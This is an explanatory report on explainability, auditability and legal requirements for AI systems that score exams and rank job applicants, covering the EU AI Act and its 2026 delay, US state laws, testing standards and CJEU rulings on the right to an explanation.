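# Explainability and auditability requirements for AI systems that grade and assess people

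## What AI evaluators do, and what it means to explain or audit one

An AI evaluator is a system that scores, ranks or rates a person or their work for use in a decision about that person. Some score exam essays, and others rank job applicants, rate recorded interviews or sort candidates for university places. Lenders have scored borrowers by formula for much longer. A decision is high-stakes when it determines whether someone gets something important, such as a qualification, a job or a loan. The organisation that builds or sells the system is the provider, and the organisation that uses it on people is the deployer. An exam board that builds and uses its own scoring engine is both.

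Automated essay scoring predates the current wave of AI. According to *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for Ofqual, England's qualifications regulator, it is well established in the Graduate Record Examination, which many American graduate schools use in admissions, and in the TOEFL test of English. Exam boards want such systems mainly to cut the time and cost of marking, and sometimes in the hope of more consistent marks. In England, some 240 exam boards and other awarding organisations issue about 11 million certificates a year (Ofqual, 2024). The most capable systems are now large language models, which learn to predict text by training on enormous amounts of it. Even their designers cannot readily trace why one of them gives an essay a 3 and not a 4.

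### Five roles

How much an evaluator's output matters depends on where the deployer puts it in the process.

When an AI system is the sole marker, it gives the score and no person looks at the work. Ofqual does not allow this in the qualifications it regulates.

When the system is the first marker, it scores every response, and people then review all of them or a sample. Williamson notes that full review saves no labour, and that reviewers who see the machine's mark first may anchor on it or accept it without checking. Sampling saves labour, but if a reviewer finds a bad mark, the board must either re-mark everything or re-mark only the responses with the same fault, which means judging some candidates by slightly different criteria from the rest.

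When the system is the second marker, it and a person score the same response separately, and the board averages or adds the two marks. If the marks differ by more than a set amount, another person reads the response. In one variant, the board combines the human mark with the system's features in a weighted formula, which can produce a final score that neither marker gave.

When the system is used as a quality check, it marks in parallel with a human, but only the human mark counts. A large gap between the two marks triggers a second human reading or sends the human marker for more training. This avoids anchoring the marker to the system's mark, though whoever settles the discrepancy still has to judge which mark to trust.

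As a screener, the system decides whose work a person sees at all. In exams, this can mean that the system marks most responses and passes the doubtful ones to people. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, an industry statement from the e-Assessment Association, describes an unnamed project in which marks agreed with moderated benchmark marking more than 91% of the time across tens of thousands of responses, and the system referred low-confidence responses to human reviewers. This arrangement is only as reliable as the system's confidence estimates, and language models are often poor at estimating their own accuracy.

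In hiring, the AI screener's role as decision-maker is easier to miss because a recruiter is also involved. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the system ranks them, and a recruiter opens only the top 50 files. The system made the decision for the other 950 applicants. The legal scholar Tjong Tjin Tai, whom Williamson cites, takes a similar view, treating an AI system as the decision-maker whenever its output takes effect automatically, even if an employee formally passes it on without challenging it.

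### Four types of scorer

Williamson distinguishes four kinds of AI scorer. They work in quite different ways, and what a deployer can explain depends heavily on which kind it has.

A feature-based engine turns each response into a list of measurements that its designers chose, such as vocabulary complexity or length; there may be 1,500 of them. The designers then give each measurement a weight by fitting a statistical model to responses that people have already marked. To score a new essay, the engine measures it and applies the weights. An expert can follow every step, but the engine can still be a poor one. Adding essay length, for instance, may bring its marks closer to those of human markers while contributing nothing to the measurement of the construct, the ability or quality that the assessment is meant to measure.

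A trained neural network also learns from human-marked responses, but it forms its own features across many layers of adjustable numbers, which can run into the millions or billions. No one can tell by reading these numbers how they combine to produce a mark, even though the trained network gives the same response the same mark every time.

A fine-tuned language model starts from a general model, such as Google's BERT, that has already learned from a large amount of text. The builder then trains it on marked responses. The builder controls the marked responses but usually knows little about the text the general model learned from.

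A prompted general model gets no such training. The deployer gives a model like GPT-4 the mark scheme, perhaps with a few marked examples, and asks for a mark. This is appealing in a system like England's, where boards write new questions for each exam session and rarely try them out beforehand, so no marked responses exist to train on. But giving the model the mark scheme does not guarantee that its marks will follow it, so the board has to test whether they do.

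| | Feature-based engine | Trained neural network | Fine-tuned language model | Prompted general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an expert read how it reaches a mark? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Same response, same mark every time? | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Can the builder fully specify the training data? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Does the builder control the training data? | Yes | Yes | Only the marked responses | No |
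| Possible bias from human marking? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Possible bias from other training data? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Two of Williamson's classifications need qualifying. The "no" on human marking bias for the prompted model can hold only if the prompt contains no human-marked examples, since these can carry the markers' habits into the model's marking. "Not necessarily" repeatable also understates the practical problem, because language models can give different outputs for identical input even at the setting meant to remove randomness, and providers sometimes update a model without announcing it. In work that Williamson reviews, Tate and colleagues turned the randomness setting down and found that marks became more variable for some models and some groups of writers, for reasons nobody has explained.

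Builders also mix the types. A neural network can extract features that a simple regression then combines, or thousands of hand-chosen features can go into a network that no one can interpret. Calling a product "feature-based" therefore doesn't tell a buyer whether an expert can follow it. In 2023 the US National Center for Education Statistics ran a public challenge to score open-ended mathematics answers. *Interpretability from the Ground Up* (Kim, Hardy and colleagues, 2025) reports that several entries came close to human accuracy, but none met the organisers' criteria for interpretability.

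### An essay that fails by half a point

An invented case makes the vocabulary easier to pin down. A candidate writes an essay for a qualification. An AI evaluator rates it on a rubric with six levels and gives it 3 for content, 4 for organisation and 5 for language. The board weights the ratings and adds them:

0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.8 + 1.2 + 0.5 = 3.5

The pass mark is 4.0, so the candidate fails.

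Anyone can check this sum and see what would have changed the result. One more level for content would have given 4.1, a pass, while one more level each for organisation and language would have given 3.9, still a fail. The result therefore depends largely on the 3 for content, which the formula does not explain. An expert can trace that 3 back to particular measurements and weights if a feature-based engine produced it, but if a prompted language model did, the readable part of the process begins only after the model has judged the content.

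Transparency means telling the relevant people that an AI evaluator is being used, and when, how and why. The board is transparent if it tells candidates before the exam that a language model will rate their essays and that a person will review results near the pass mark. It can do this even if it cannot explain any of the individual ratings.

Explainability is how far the relevant people can find out and understand why the system gave a particular score. Williamson takes this definition from the UK government's 2023 framework for regulating AI, and warns that usage varies in the research literature. A model is interpretable if an expert can read its workings and follow them from input to score. If nobody can read the model directly, the alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the score produced afterwards by a separate method or by the model itself.

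Such an account is faithful if it reports what actually determined the score, however plausible or implausible it sounds. Johnson (2025), in *Responsible AI for Measurement and Learning*, a report from the American testing organisation ETS, gives a simple example of failure. A system explains its scores by the presence of certain keywords, when in fact spelling, grammar and length also count. The scores might be perfectly sound and the explanation would still be wrong. (The reasons that language models state for their own scores raise the same doubt.)

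Besides faithfulness, Kim and colleagues want the inputs to be identifiable elements of the student's work that a human can understand, the reasoning to break into well-defined steps, and a person to be able to take over any step. A marker who thinks the content deserved a 4 can replace the 3 and recompute the total, so the board's weighting formula meets the last condition, but the step that produced the 3 may not.

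An AI evaluator is auditable if it leaves enough records, and allows enough access, for someone else to check how scores were made and whether they were sound. For the failed essay, the records would include the text as the system received it, the three ratings, the model version, the prompt, the weights, and any change a person made afterwards. A system can be auditable or explainable without being both. With enough access, an auditor could run 10,000 essays through a scorer whose workings no one can interpret and discover that it rates second-language writers lower on content than human markers do. A board might use a simple formula that anyone can follow but keep no record of which version it ran in June.

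A bias audit is a check, usually statistical, for differences between groups in how an evaluator scores or selects people. A common measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If 60% of one group pass and 45% of another, the second group's ratio is 0.75. A low ratio calls for investigation, but it is not enough to tell a biased scorer from a real difference in what the two groups wrote.

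Researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa to compare a system's marks with a person's. It corrects for the agreement expected by chance and penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so on the six-level rubric a gap of two levels counts four times as much as a gap of one. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Agreement is only part of a validity argument, which is a reasoned case, supported by evidence, that scores mean what people use them to mean. For the essay, that argument would have to show that the content rating tracks what candidates know about the subject. Human oversight refers to the arrangements that let a person understand, check, override or stop the evaluator.

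### Who is asking

An explanation that serves one reader can be useless to another. Johnson gives the example of a system that rates communication skills from a video interview, where a candidate looking for feedback and a hiring manager making a choice need different explanations of the same rating. Kim and colleagues distinguish the needs of test takers, assessment developers, and people who rely on the results. The essay case involves at least five parties with different needs.

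The candidate wants to know why she failed and whether to appeal. Telling her "Content counted for 60% and yours was at level 3" is a start, but she needs an explanation of how level 3 differs from level 4 that refers to her own paragraphs. Even a faithful list of 1,500 weights would not help her.

A marker who reviews the essay has the narrower task of deciding whether to accept or overrule the 3. She needs to see which passages led to the rating. She also needs to know where the system tends to go wrong, such as on unusual but correct answers.

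The awarding body has to justify thousands of scores, so it is less concerned with any single essay than with patterns across essays. It needs to know whether the content rating responds to content for the whole range of candidates, and whether the scorer can be reused on next year's question. Kim and colleagues add that explanations help developers find the part of a model that is causing problems when the candidates or the criteria change.

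A regulator checks whether the board's process meets the rules. Ofqual's conditions require boards to apply their criteria consistently, whoever the candidate is, and to take account of all the admissible evidence in a response. A board that uses an unreadable scorer will find it hard to show that it has met the second requirement. It can show that it fed in the whole essay, but as Williamson points out, without further tests nobody would know if the system had based its mark on the first half and ignored the rest.

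A court reviewing an essay's grade needs evidence of how that essay was graded at the time, in a form the other side can challenge. It needs to know which version of the system ran, what criteria it was supposed to apply, who had the authority to change the result, and whether anyone used that authority. A general account of how the model works would not provide this evidence, and neither would an explanation that the board generated for the hearing.

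An exam board can therefore satisfy its statisticians and its regulator without giving the candidate an explanation she can understand. Williamson treats this as a real possibility for exam marking and as a risk to public trust, on which the value of a qualification depends.

### What the deployer owes

People who agree that the failed candidate deserves something disagree about what. Some think she should get an explanation of her own result, in terms she can understand and contest. Others think explanations added to an unreadable model are too unreliable for high-stakes decisions, and that the board should use a model an expert can read. A third group wants, above all, proof that the scores are valid and fair, because a readable formula can still measure the wrong thing and few candidates can check one. A fourth group thinks a human must make the judgement and answer for it, however well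 the system performs. A board could try to meet all four demands, and the dispute is mostly over which of them can replace the others when money or technology is limited.

Much of that dispute depends on questions of fact. One is whether the reasons a language model gives for a score actually determined the score. If they didn't, the easiest way of explaining results to candidates fails, and the case for readable scorers gets stronger. Another is whether human reviewers catch the system's errors, since a reviewer who approves nearly everything provides little oversight. The view that relies on proof requires audits to find faults and deployers to correct them. All four views depend on records. If the board cannot tell, six months later, which model produced the 3 for content and from what text, it cannot reliably explain, audit or correct that rating.

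## Which laws and professional standards apply, and from when

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, contains the most detailed legal duties for AI systems that assess people, but in July 2026 EU legislators postponed most of them to 2 December 2027. Colorado and California have narrower rules due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's amended employment law took effect on 1 January 2026. Professional bodies in testing have called for much of the same documentation for years, but they cannot impose fines.

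### The uses the EU treats as high-risk

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists them by use, whatever the technique, so a feature-based engine and a prompted language model that mark the same exam face the same rules. (A formula that people wrote entirely by hand may not count as an AI system at all.)

In education, the list covers systems that decide admissions or assign people to institutions, evaluate what students have learned, judge what level of education someone should receive, or monitor tests for cheating. In employment, it covers recruitment and selection, including targeting job adverts, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. It also covers promotion, dismissal, performance monitoring, and allocating work according to people's behaviour or traits. The list also includes credit scoring of individuals.

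Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk because it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past human decisions, or does preparatory work for a human assessment. A system that profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates personal aspects of them from their data, is never exempt.

The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives worked examples of which systems are high-risk and which are exempt. A system that proposes grades for tests counting towards a final result is high-risk, as is a learning assistant whose end-of-unit reports a teacher uses when grading. A calculator that only averages existing grades is exempt. For the failed essay, a tool that only weighted and added the three ratings would be exempt, but the model that supplied the 3 for content would be high-risk.

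The examples are less helpful for AI used as a quality check. The Commission exempts a tool that flags when an instructor's grading departs from their earlier pattern, provided a person then investigates. An AI that marks in parallel for an exam board scores the essays themselves, and its mark can lead to a changed result, so the board would be unwise to assume the tool is exempt.

The European Commission's *Employment* examples are equally broad. A system that scores applicants' written or spoken answers and ranks them for interview is high-risk. So is a tool that ranks CVs, even if recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decisions. Tools that schedule interviews or check an applicant's bar membership are exempt. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, likewise tells employers that having a human make the final decision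 does not by itself stop a tool from being high-risk. The guidelines were still a draft at the end of June 2026, although the Act had given the Commission until February to publish them.

A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before it markets the system, and national authorities can ask for that reasoning. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

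### Who must hold which document

If an exam board buys an essay scorer from a software company, the company is the provider and is responsible for most of the paperwork.

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and test the system against metrics set in advance. For an essay scorer, one such risk is that second-language writers get lower content marks than they deserve. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18, which matters for most school exams.

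Article 10 requires the company to know where its training and test data came from, how people labelled them, and what biases they might contain. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. In essay scoring the labels are human marks, so the company needs a record of how the markers worked as well as the marked scripts.

Article 15 of the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no numerical minimum for quadratic weighted kappa or any other measure. The provider chooses its measures and declares the results in the instructions for use.

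All this goes into the technical documentation, which the provider prepares before putting the system on the market. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires this file to give the system's purpose, its version and how that version relates to earlier ones, and the versions of the software it depends on. The file must also include the main design choices, descriptions of the data, and signed and dated test reports. The board does not automatically receive it. Under the rule reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, the provider keeps the file for the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market, together with its quality management records and its signed declaration that the system complies.

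The board does receive the instructions for use. RGPD's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers* requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and limitations, the circumstances that could create risks, and how to collect and read its logs. Where appropriate, they must also report performance for particular groups. They are written for the board, but a failed candidate has no right under this article to see them.

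The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, so that people can spot risks and monitor how the system is working. It prescribes a minimum list of log entries only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. It does not expressly require an essay scorer's log to contain the essay, the ratings or the prompt.

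The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose requires it. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* covers the provider's duty, and the European Commission's *Article 26* covers the deployer's. The provider's general description of how the scorer works could therefore be kept more than nine years longer than the record of how it scored a particular candidate.

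Article 26 sets out the board's other duties. It must follow the system's instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, and make sure any input data it controls are relevant and representative. It must monitor the system, report serious incidents, and suspend use if the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must tell candidates that it is using the system on them. An employer must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at the workplace.

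Public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and lenders that score individuals' credit must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. A state university that ranks applicants would have to do this, but an ordinary private employer would not. The 2026 amendments let deployers reuse parts of the impact assessment they already make under data protection law.

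No outside body has to check that an essay scorer or a hiring tool meets these requirements before it goes on sale. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can require assessment by an independent body, as the EU's legislators repeat in the recitals of the 2026 amendments. Providers of other systems assess their own compliance and sign the declaration. The file makes a later audit possible, but an authority has to request it.

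If the board builds its own scorer by prompting a general-purpose model, it becomes the scorer's provider under Article 25, which covers any organisation that turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. The board would then have to produce a technical file on a scorer whose underlying model was trained on data the board has never seen. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which made the amendments, requires the original provider to hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. A separate rule requires companies that supply models for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information and access they will give. This may secure some of the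 information and access the board needs, but the board should get that agreement before it marks any scripts.

### What the EU postponed and what it left alone

Most of the AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. For Annex III uses, Regulation 2026/1744 postponed Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, to 2 December 2027. These sections contain the classification rules, the requirements for systems, and the duties of providers and deployers. They include the technical file requirement and the duty to tell candidates about the system.

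The rules will apply to systems on the market before 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. The relevant date for each system is when the first unit of its type and model went on the market. A company that first sells an essay scorer in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design to new customers in 2029 with no technical file. Replacing the underlying language model would very likely count as a significant change, but it is less clear whether rewriting a prompt would. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, regardless of when they went on the market.

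The amendments did not change Annex III, so the high-risk uses in education and employment are the same as before. The text on risk management, logging, instructions for use, accuracy and deployers' duties is also unchanged. The changes to other duties mostly reduce paperwork. Small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, may use a simplified form for the technical documentation, and a provider's quality management system can be proportionate to its size.

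Providers of high-risk systems could already process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or disability, where this was strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Article 4a now extends that permission to deployers, under the same safeguards, which could help auditors. An exam board, for example, could use disability data to check whether a scorer treats disabled candidates differently, if other data were not enough.

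Several rules already apply. Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. This rules out some features of early video-interview products. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*, the transparency rules in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. Under these rules, a chatbot that interviews applicants must generally make clear that it is an AI. Data protection law still applies in full, and the amendments did not expressly postpone Article 86, which covers the right to an explanation.

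### Colorado, California and Illinois

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026. It replaces SB 24-205, a broad AI law passed in 2024 that never took effect and would have required deployers of high-risk systems to run risk management programmes and carry out impact assessments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that the new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, and requires transparency and documentation. Both laws cover decisions about education and employment.

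The main deadline in Colorado's act gives a deployer 30 days after an adverse decision to send the person a plain-language description of the tool's role, according to the General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. People can also ask for correction of factual errors in their data and for human review. The state attorney general enforces the law as a matter of consumer protection.

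Colorado's attorney general must issue rules on the notices by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. By June 2026 the office had taken informal comments and was asking for more input before drafting the rules. Deployers may therefore have very little time between the final rules and the first notices they owe.

The courts could also change the timetable. The AI company x.AI had sued over the 2024 law, and in May 2026 Davis Wright Tremaine expected the new law to start on time unless that case delayed it. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* adds that the attorney general had agreed not to enforce the 2024 law that summer, and that a federal executive order against state AI laws added to the uncertainty.

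California has similar rules under its privacy law. Businesses must comply with the rules on automated decisions by 1 January 2027, according to *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), from the state's privacy agency, the CPPA. A separate duty to assess privacy risks began a year earlier. The automated decision rules cover employment, education, housing and finance, among other things. According to Fisher Phillips' *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies*, before using automated decision technology, a business must tell people what the technology is for, how it works, and how to opt out or appeal.

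California and Colorado use different tests for which tools their rules cover. California's rules apply to technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision making, according to the definition quoted in Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope*. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, actually analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Colorado's rules apply if the tool materially influenced the result, even if an attentive human was in charge.

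If a recruiter with 1,000 applicants opens only the top 50 files, the ranking has replaced human judgement for the other 950, so both California's and Colorado's rules should apply to those decisions. If the recruiter reads each of the 50 files carefully and can depart from the ranking, the decisions on those applicants may fall outside California's rules. They would probably still fall under Colorado's, because the ranking determined whose files the recruiter read.

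California's rules also bind fewer organisations, generally only medium-sized and large for-profit businesses (Argento, Gordon and Ray, *California's Long-Awaited Final Regulations*). They therefore mostly exclude public universities and non-profit testing organisations, which leaves much of education uncovered. Separate rules under the state's anti-discrimination law, effective 1 October 2025 according to Akin, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, compared with the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs.

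Illinois's amendments to its Human Rights Act have applied since 1 January 2026. An employer breaks the law if its use of AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, even unintentionally. The amendments also ban using postcodes as a stand-in for protected characteristics. Employers must notify employees when they use AI for these purposes, and the state's human rights department sets the details by rule. The statute doesn't require an audit or a technical file, although an employer accused of discrimination would struggle to defend itself without records. By contrast, New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of hiring tools since 2023.

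### What the testing profession expects

The main professional text in the United States is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. The associations have no direct legal power over test makers, but the US Department of Education draws on the *Standards* when it reviews states' school tests.

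Under Standard 4.19, developers of automated scoring for complex responses should document what responses at each score level look like and the theory and evidence behind the algorithm. The commentary recommends obtaining evidence, before live use, that the automated scores agree with human scores and do not disadvantage particular groups. Other standards call for records of the algorithm's accuracy and of any systematic scoring errors.

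The associations accepted that companies would keep their scoring rules secret, partly because candidates who knew the rules could exploit them. When the rules are secret, developers should describe the algorithm in general terms and may have independent experts examine it under a confidentiality agreement. This suits feature-based engines, which have a list of rules to inspect, but an expert would learn more about a language model by testing it. The associations are revising the 2014 edition, which remains the reference until they finish.

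The *Standards* go beyond the AI Act by requiring a reasoned link between the score and the construct. An essay scorer that relied heavily on length could have a good accuracy figure under Article 15 and still lack that link.

The International Test Commission and the Association of Test Publishers jointly issued *Guidelines for Technology-Based Assessment* in 2022. The guidelines cover automated scoring, test delivery, security, privacy and fairness, and call for evidence on how developers built and checked a scoring method. They are international in scope, which is useful for a test taken in many countries.

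For hiring, the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, the American body for workplace psychologists, published guidance on AI-based assessments in 2023, before any of the deadlines above. It supplements the society's general principles for selection procedures, last revised in 2018. Under the guidance, scores should be fair, job-related, consistent, and able to predict performance or another relevant outcome. Developers should document every step and decision in building, scoring and interpreting the assessment in enough detail for someone else to verify and audit it, which is close to this field's definition of auditability.

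### ISO and European technical standards

International standards are available now, but they mostly concern how an organisation manages AI. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, and outside auditors can certify a company against it. Certification shows that the company has a process for handling risks, but not that a particular essay score is right. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) gives guidance on risk management, and ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on assessing a system's impact on people. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) describes approaches to explainability. ISO 10667, last revised in 2020, covers assessment services at work, including the obligations between client and supplier.

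Harmonised European standards are meant to give providers a safe way to comply with the AI Act. If a provider follows a standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working on these standards since 2023 and missed their original 2025 deadline. The standards cover risk management, data, bias, logging, transparency, accuracy and quality management. The quality management draft, prEN 18286, was the first to go out for public comment, in October 2025.

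The logging standard may matter most to an exam board, because Article 12 leaves largely open what a scorer's log must contain. Even a finished standard is unlikely to specify what an essay score should measure, because it has to cover every kind of high-risk system.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it demands | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: provider duties | Organisations that build or market high-risk evaluators for the EU | Risk management, data checks, technical file, logging, instructions for use, declared accuracy | 2 December 2027; older systems only after a significant design change |
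| EU AI Act: deployer duties | Organisations that use those evaluators | Following instructions, oversight, monitoring, keeping logs, telling people | As above; 2 August 2030 at the latest for public authorities |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Organisations whose tools materially influence consequential decisions | Documentation, plain-language account after an adverse decision, data correction, human review | 1 January 2027, unless litigation delays it |
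| California privacy rules | Mainly medium-sized and large for-profit businesses | Notice before use, access to information, opt-out or appeal, risk assessment | 1 January 2027; risk assessments from 1 January 2026 |
| California employment rules | Employers | No discrimination through automated systems; four years of records | 1 October 2025 |
| Illinois Human Rights Act amendments | Employers | No discriminatory effect from AI; notice of its use | 1 January 2026 |
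| *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* | Test developers and users, as professional guidance | Basis for the algorithm, accuracy evidence, scoring errors | 2014 edition current; revision under way |
| Test Commission and Publishers guidelines | Organisations that run technology-based tests, voluntarily | Evidence on scoring, security, privacy and fairness | Since 2022 |
| Industrial psychologists' AI guidance | Developers and users of hiring assessments, voluntarily | Record of every development and scoring decision | Since 2023 |
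| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that adopt it | An AI management system open to certification | Since 2023 |
| Harmonised European standards | Providers that choose them as a route to compliance | Technical detail for the AI Act's requirements | In preparation |

### The argument over the EU delay

The case for delay rests largely on those missing standards. In the recitals to Regulation 2026/1744, the legislators argue that delays in producing standards and setting up national supervisory authorities had made the burden heavier than expected and put effective application at risk. A provider that had to finish its technical file by August 2026 would have had to guess what was adequate, and might have had to redo the file later. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had already called for a two-year pause.

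Opponents thought the delay would harm the people being scored. Civil liberties groups, including the network European Digital Rights, attacked the wider package of changes as deregulation. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities supported simplification in principle but worried about postponing the core protections while AI was changing so fast. They suggested keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency.

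That suggestion was a good one. A company can reasonably want a standard before it decides how to measure accuracy or structure a log, but it can tell applicants that software is ranking them, and keep the logs it already has, without one. The legislators postponed both kinds of duty by sixteen months, a period that includes the whole summer 2027 exam season.

The legislators insisted that they were not lowering the level of protection. That is fair for the rules that will eventually apply, since the main requirements survived almost intact. It is less convincing for anyone who fails an exam or loses a job opportunity in the meantime, although data protection and discrimination law still cover them. The exemption for older systems, which was in the original Act, makes the gap longer because it now covers another sixteen months' worth of products.

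The Commission first proposed that the start date depend on when the standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest possible date. The final text sets a fixed date instead. Providers and exam boards can plan around it, but if the standards are late again, the argument made for postponement in 2026 could be made again.

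## The view that the person judged is owed an explanation

The candidate who failed by half a point can ask the board to look at her essay again, but without reasons she can't say what it should look for. She doesn't know that the system rated her content at 3, or that she failed because of it. People who think she is owed an explanation argue that she needs reasons to find an error, contest it, and do better at the resit.

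The person judged is often best placed to find an error, because she knows things the exam board doesn't. Suppose the upload cut off the last page of her essay. If the board tells her that she lost marks for having no conclusion, she will see at once that something went wrong. The board's statisticians probably never would, since one lost page barely changes an average. Bias audits compare groups, so they won't detect a fault that affects one candidate in a thousand at random. Candidates who receive reasons can check every result between them, and they have more motive to do so than anyone else.

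An appeal also works better when the person knows the reasons for the score. If a student knows that the system gave her essay a 3 because it found no counter-argument, she can point the second reader to the one in paragraph four. Without that reason, she can only ask for a re-mark, and the second reader may glance at the 3 and agree with it.

### What the EU's top court requires

The leading case in Europe is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025, C-203/22). It began when a mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company appealed, citing a trade secret, and lost in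 October 2019.

The company had told CK only that its method gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, although the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The city authority in Vienna still declined to enforce the 2019 decision, saying she already had enough information. CK challenged this in Vienna's administrative court, which asked the EU court what explanation the company owed her.

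She based her claim on Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers had argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the only passage that mentions explaining an individual decision is in a non-binding recital. The court held that Article 15 does give a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. It reasoned that the information is meant to help people use their right under Article 22 to state their views and contest an automated decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

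The company must therefore explain, concisely and in plain language, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach that result, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. A tidy account of some other calculation would not meet this requirement, and the court said that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how the real assessment came to differ so much from the score it sent her. A company must give an explanation even when the calculation is complex, so an exam board covered by this rule could not refuse the candidate one on the grounds that nobody can interpret a neural network.

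The EU court did not require the company to give CK the algorithm. An expert appointed in Vienna had wanted her to receive the formula, her value on each factor, the intervals within which different data earned the same value, and a list of scores produced by the same rule over the surrounding twelve months. With these she could have checked the company's account. The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy the law, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much different data would have changed the result.

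The expert and the court were solving different problems. CK could have used the expert's list to verify her score with a statistician's help, though she might not have understood the list herself. She can understand the explanation the court prefers, but she has to trust that it is true.

The ruling on trade secrets partly closes that gap. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person sees. The company cannot make that decision itself. Under the ruling, an Austrian law that generally refused access wherever it would compromise a business secret was incompatible with the GDPR, because a national law cannot decide the outcome in advance. An official who has the calculation can also compare it with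 the explanation, which CK could not do.

The remedy is slow, and a candidate with a university place at stake has a few weeks. The ruling came more than five years after CK had won a final and enforceable decision, and her case then had to return to Vienna for the next stage.

### When a score counts as the decision

The right to an explanation in C-203/22 covers only decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects. This seems to exclude scoring companies, since they supply a number and someone else decides. The court had addressed this issue in December 2023 in C-634/21, a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA told her only in broad terms how it calculated scores, and argued that it had not made any decision itself.

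The court held that producing the score is itself the automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court, a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the woman would have had no rights against the company that produced the score, only against the bank, which didn't know how it was calculated.

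The same reasoning applies to the recruiter who opens only the top 50 files. For applicants ranked below the top 50, the vendor's ranking is the decision, and whoever controls it owes them an explanation. The reasoning applies less well if a human examiner marks the essay separately and the board averages the two marks. The system supplies half the mark, but the decision is probably not "solely" automated, so the GDPR right probably doesn't apply.

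Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person affected by a decision ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, even if a human also took part. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The requirement to explain the main elements is useful because it also covers what the human examiner did.

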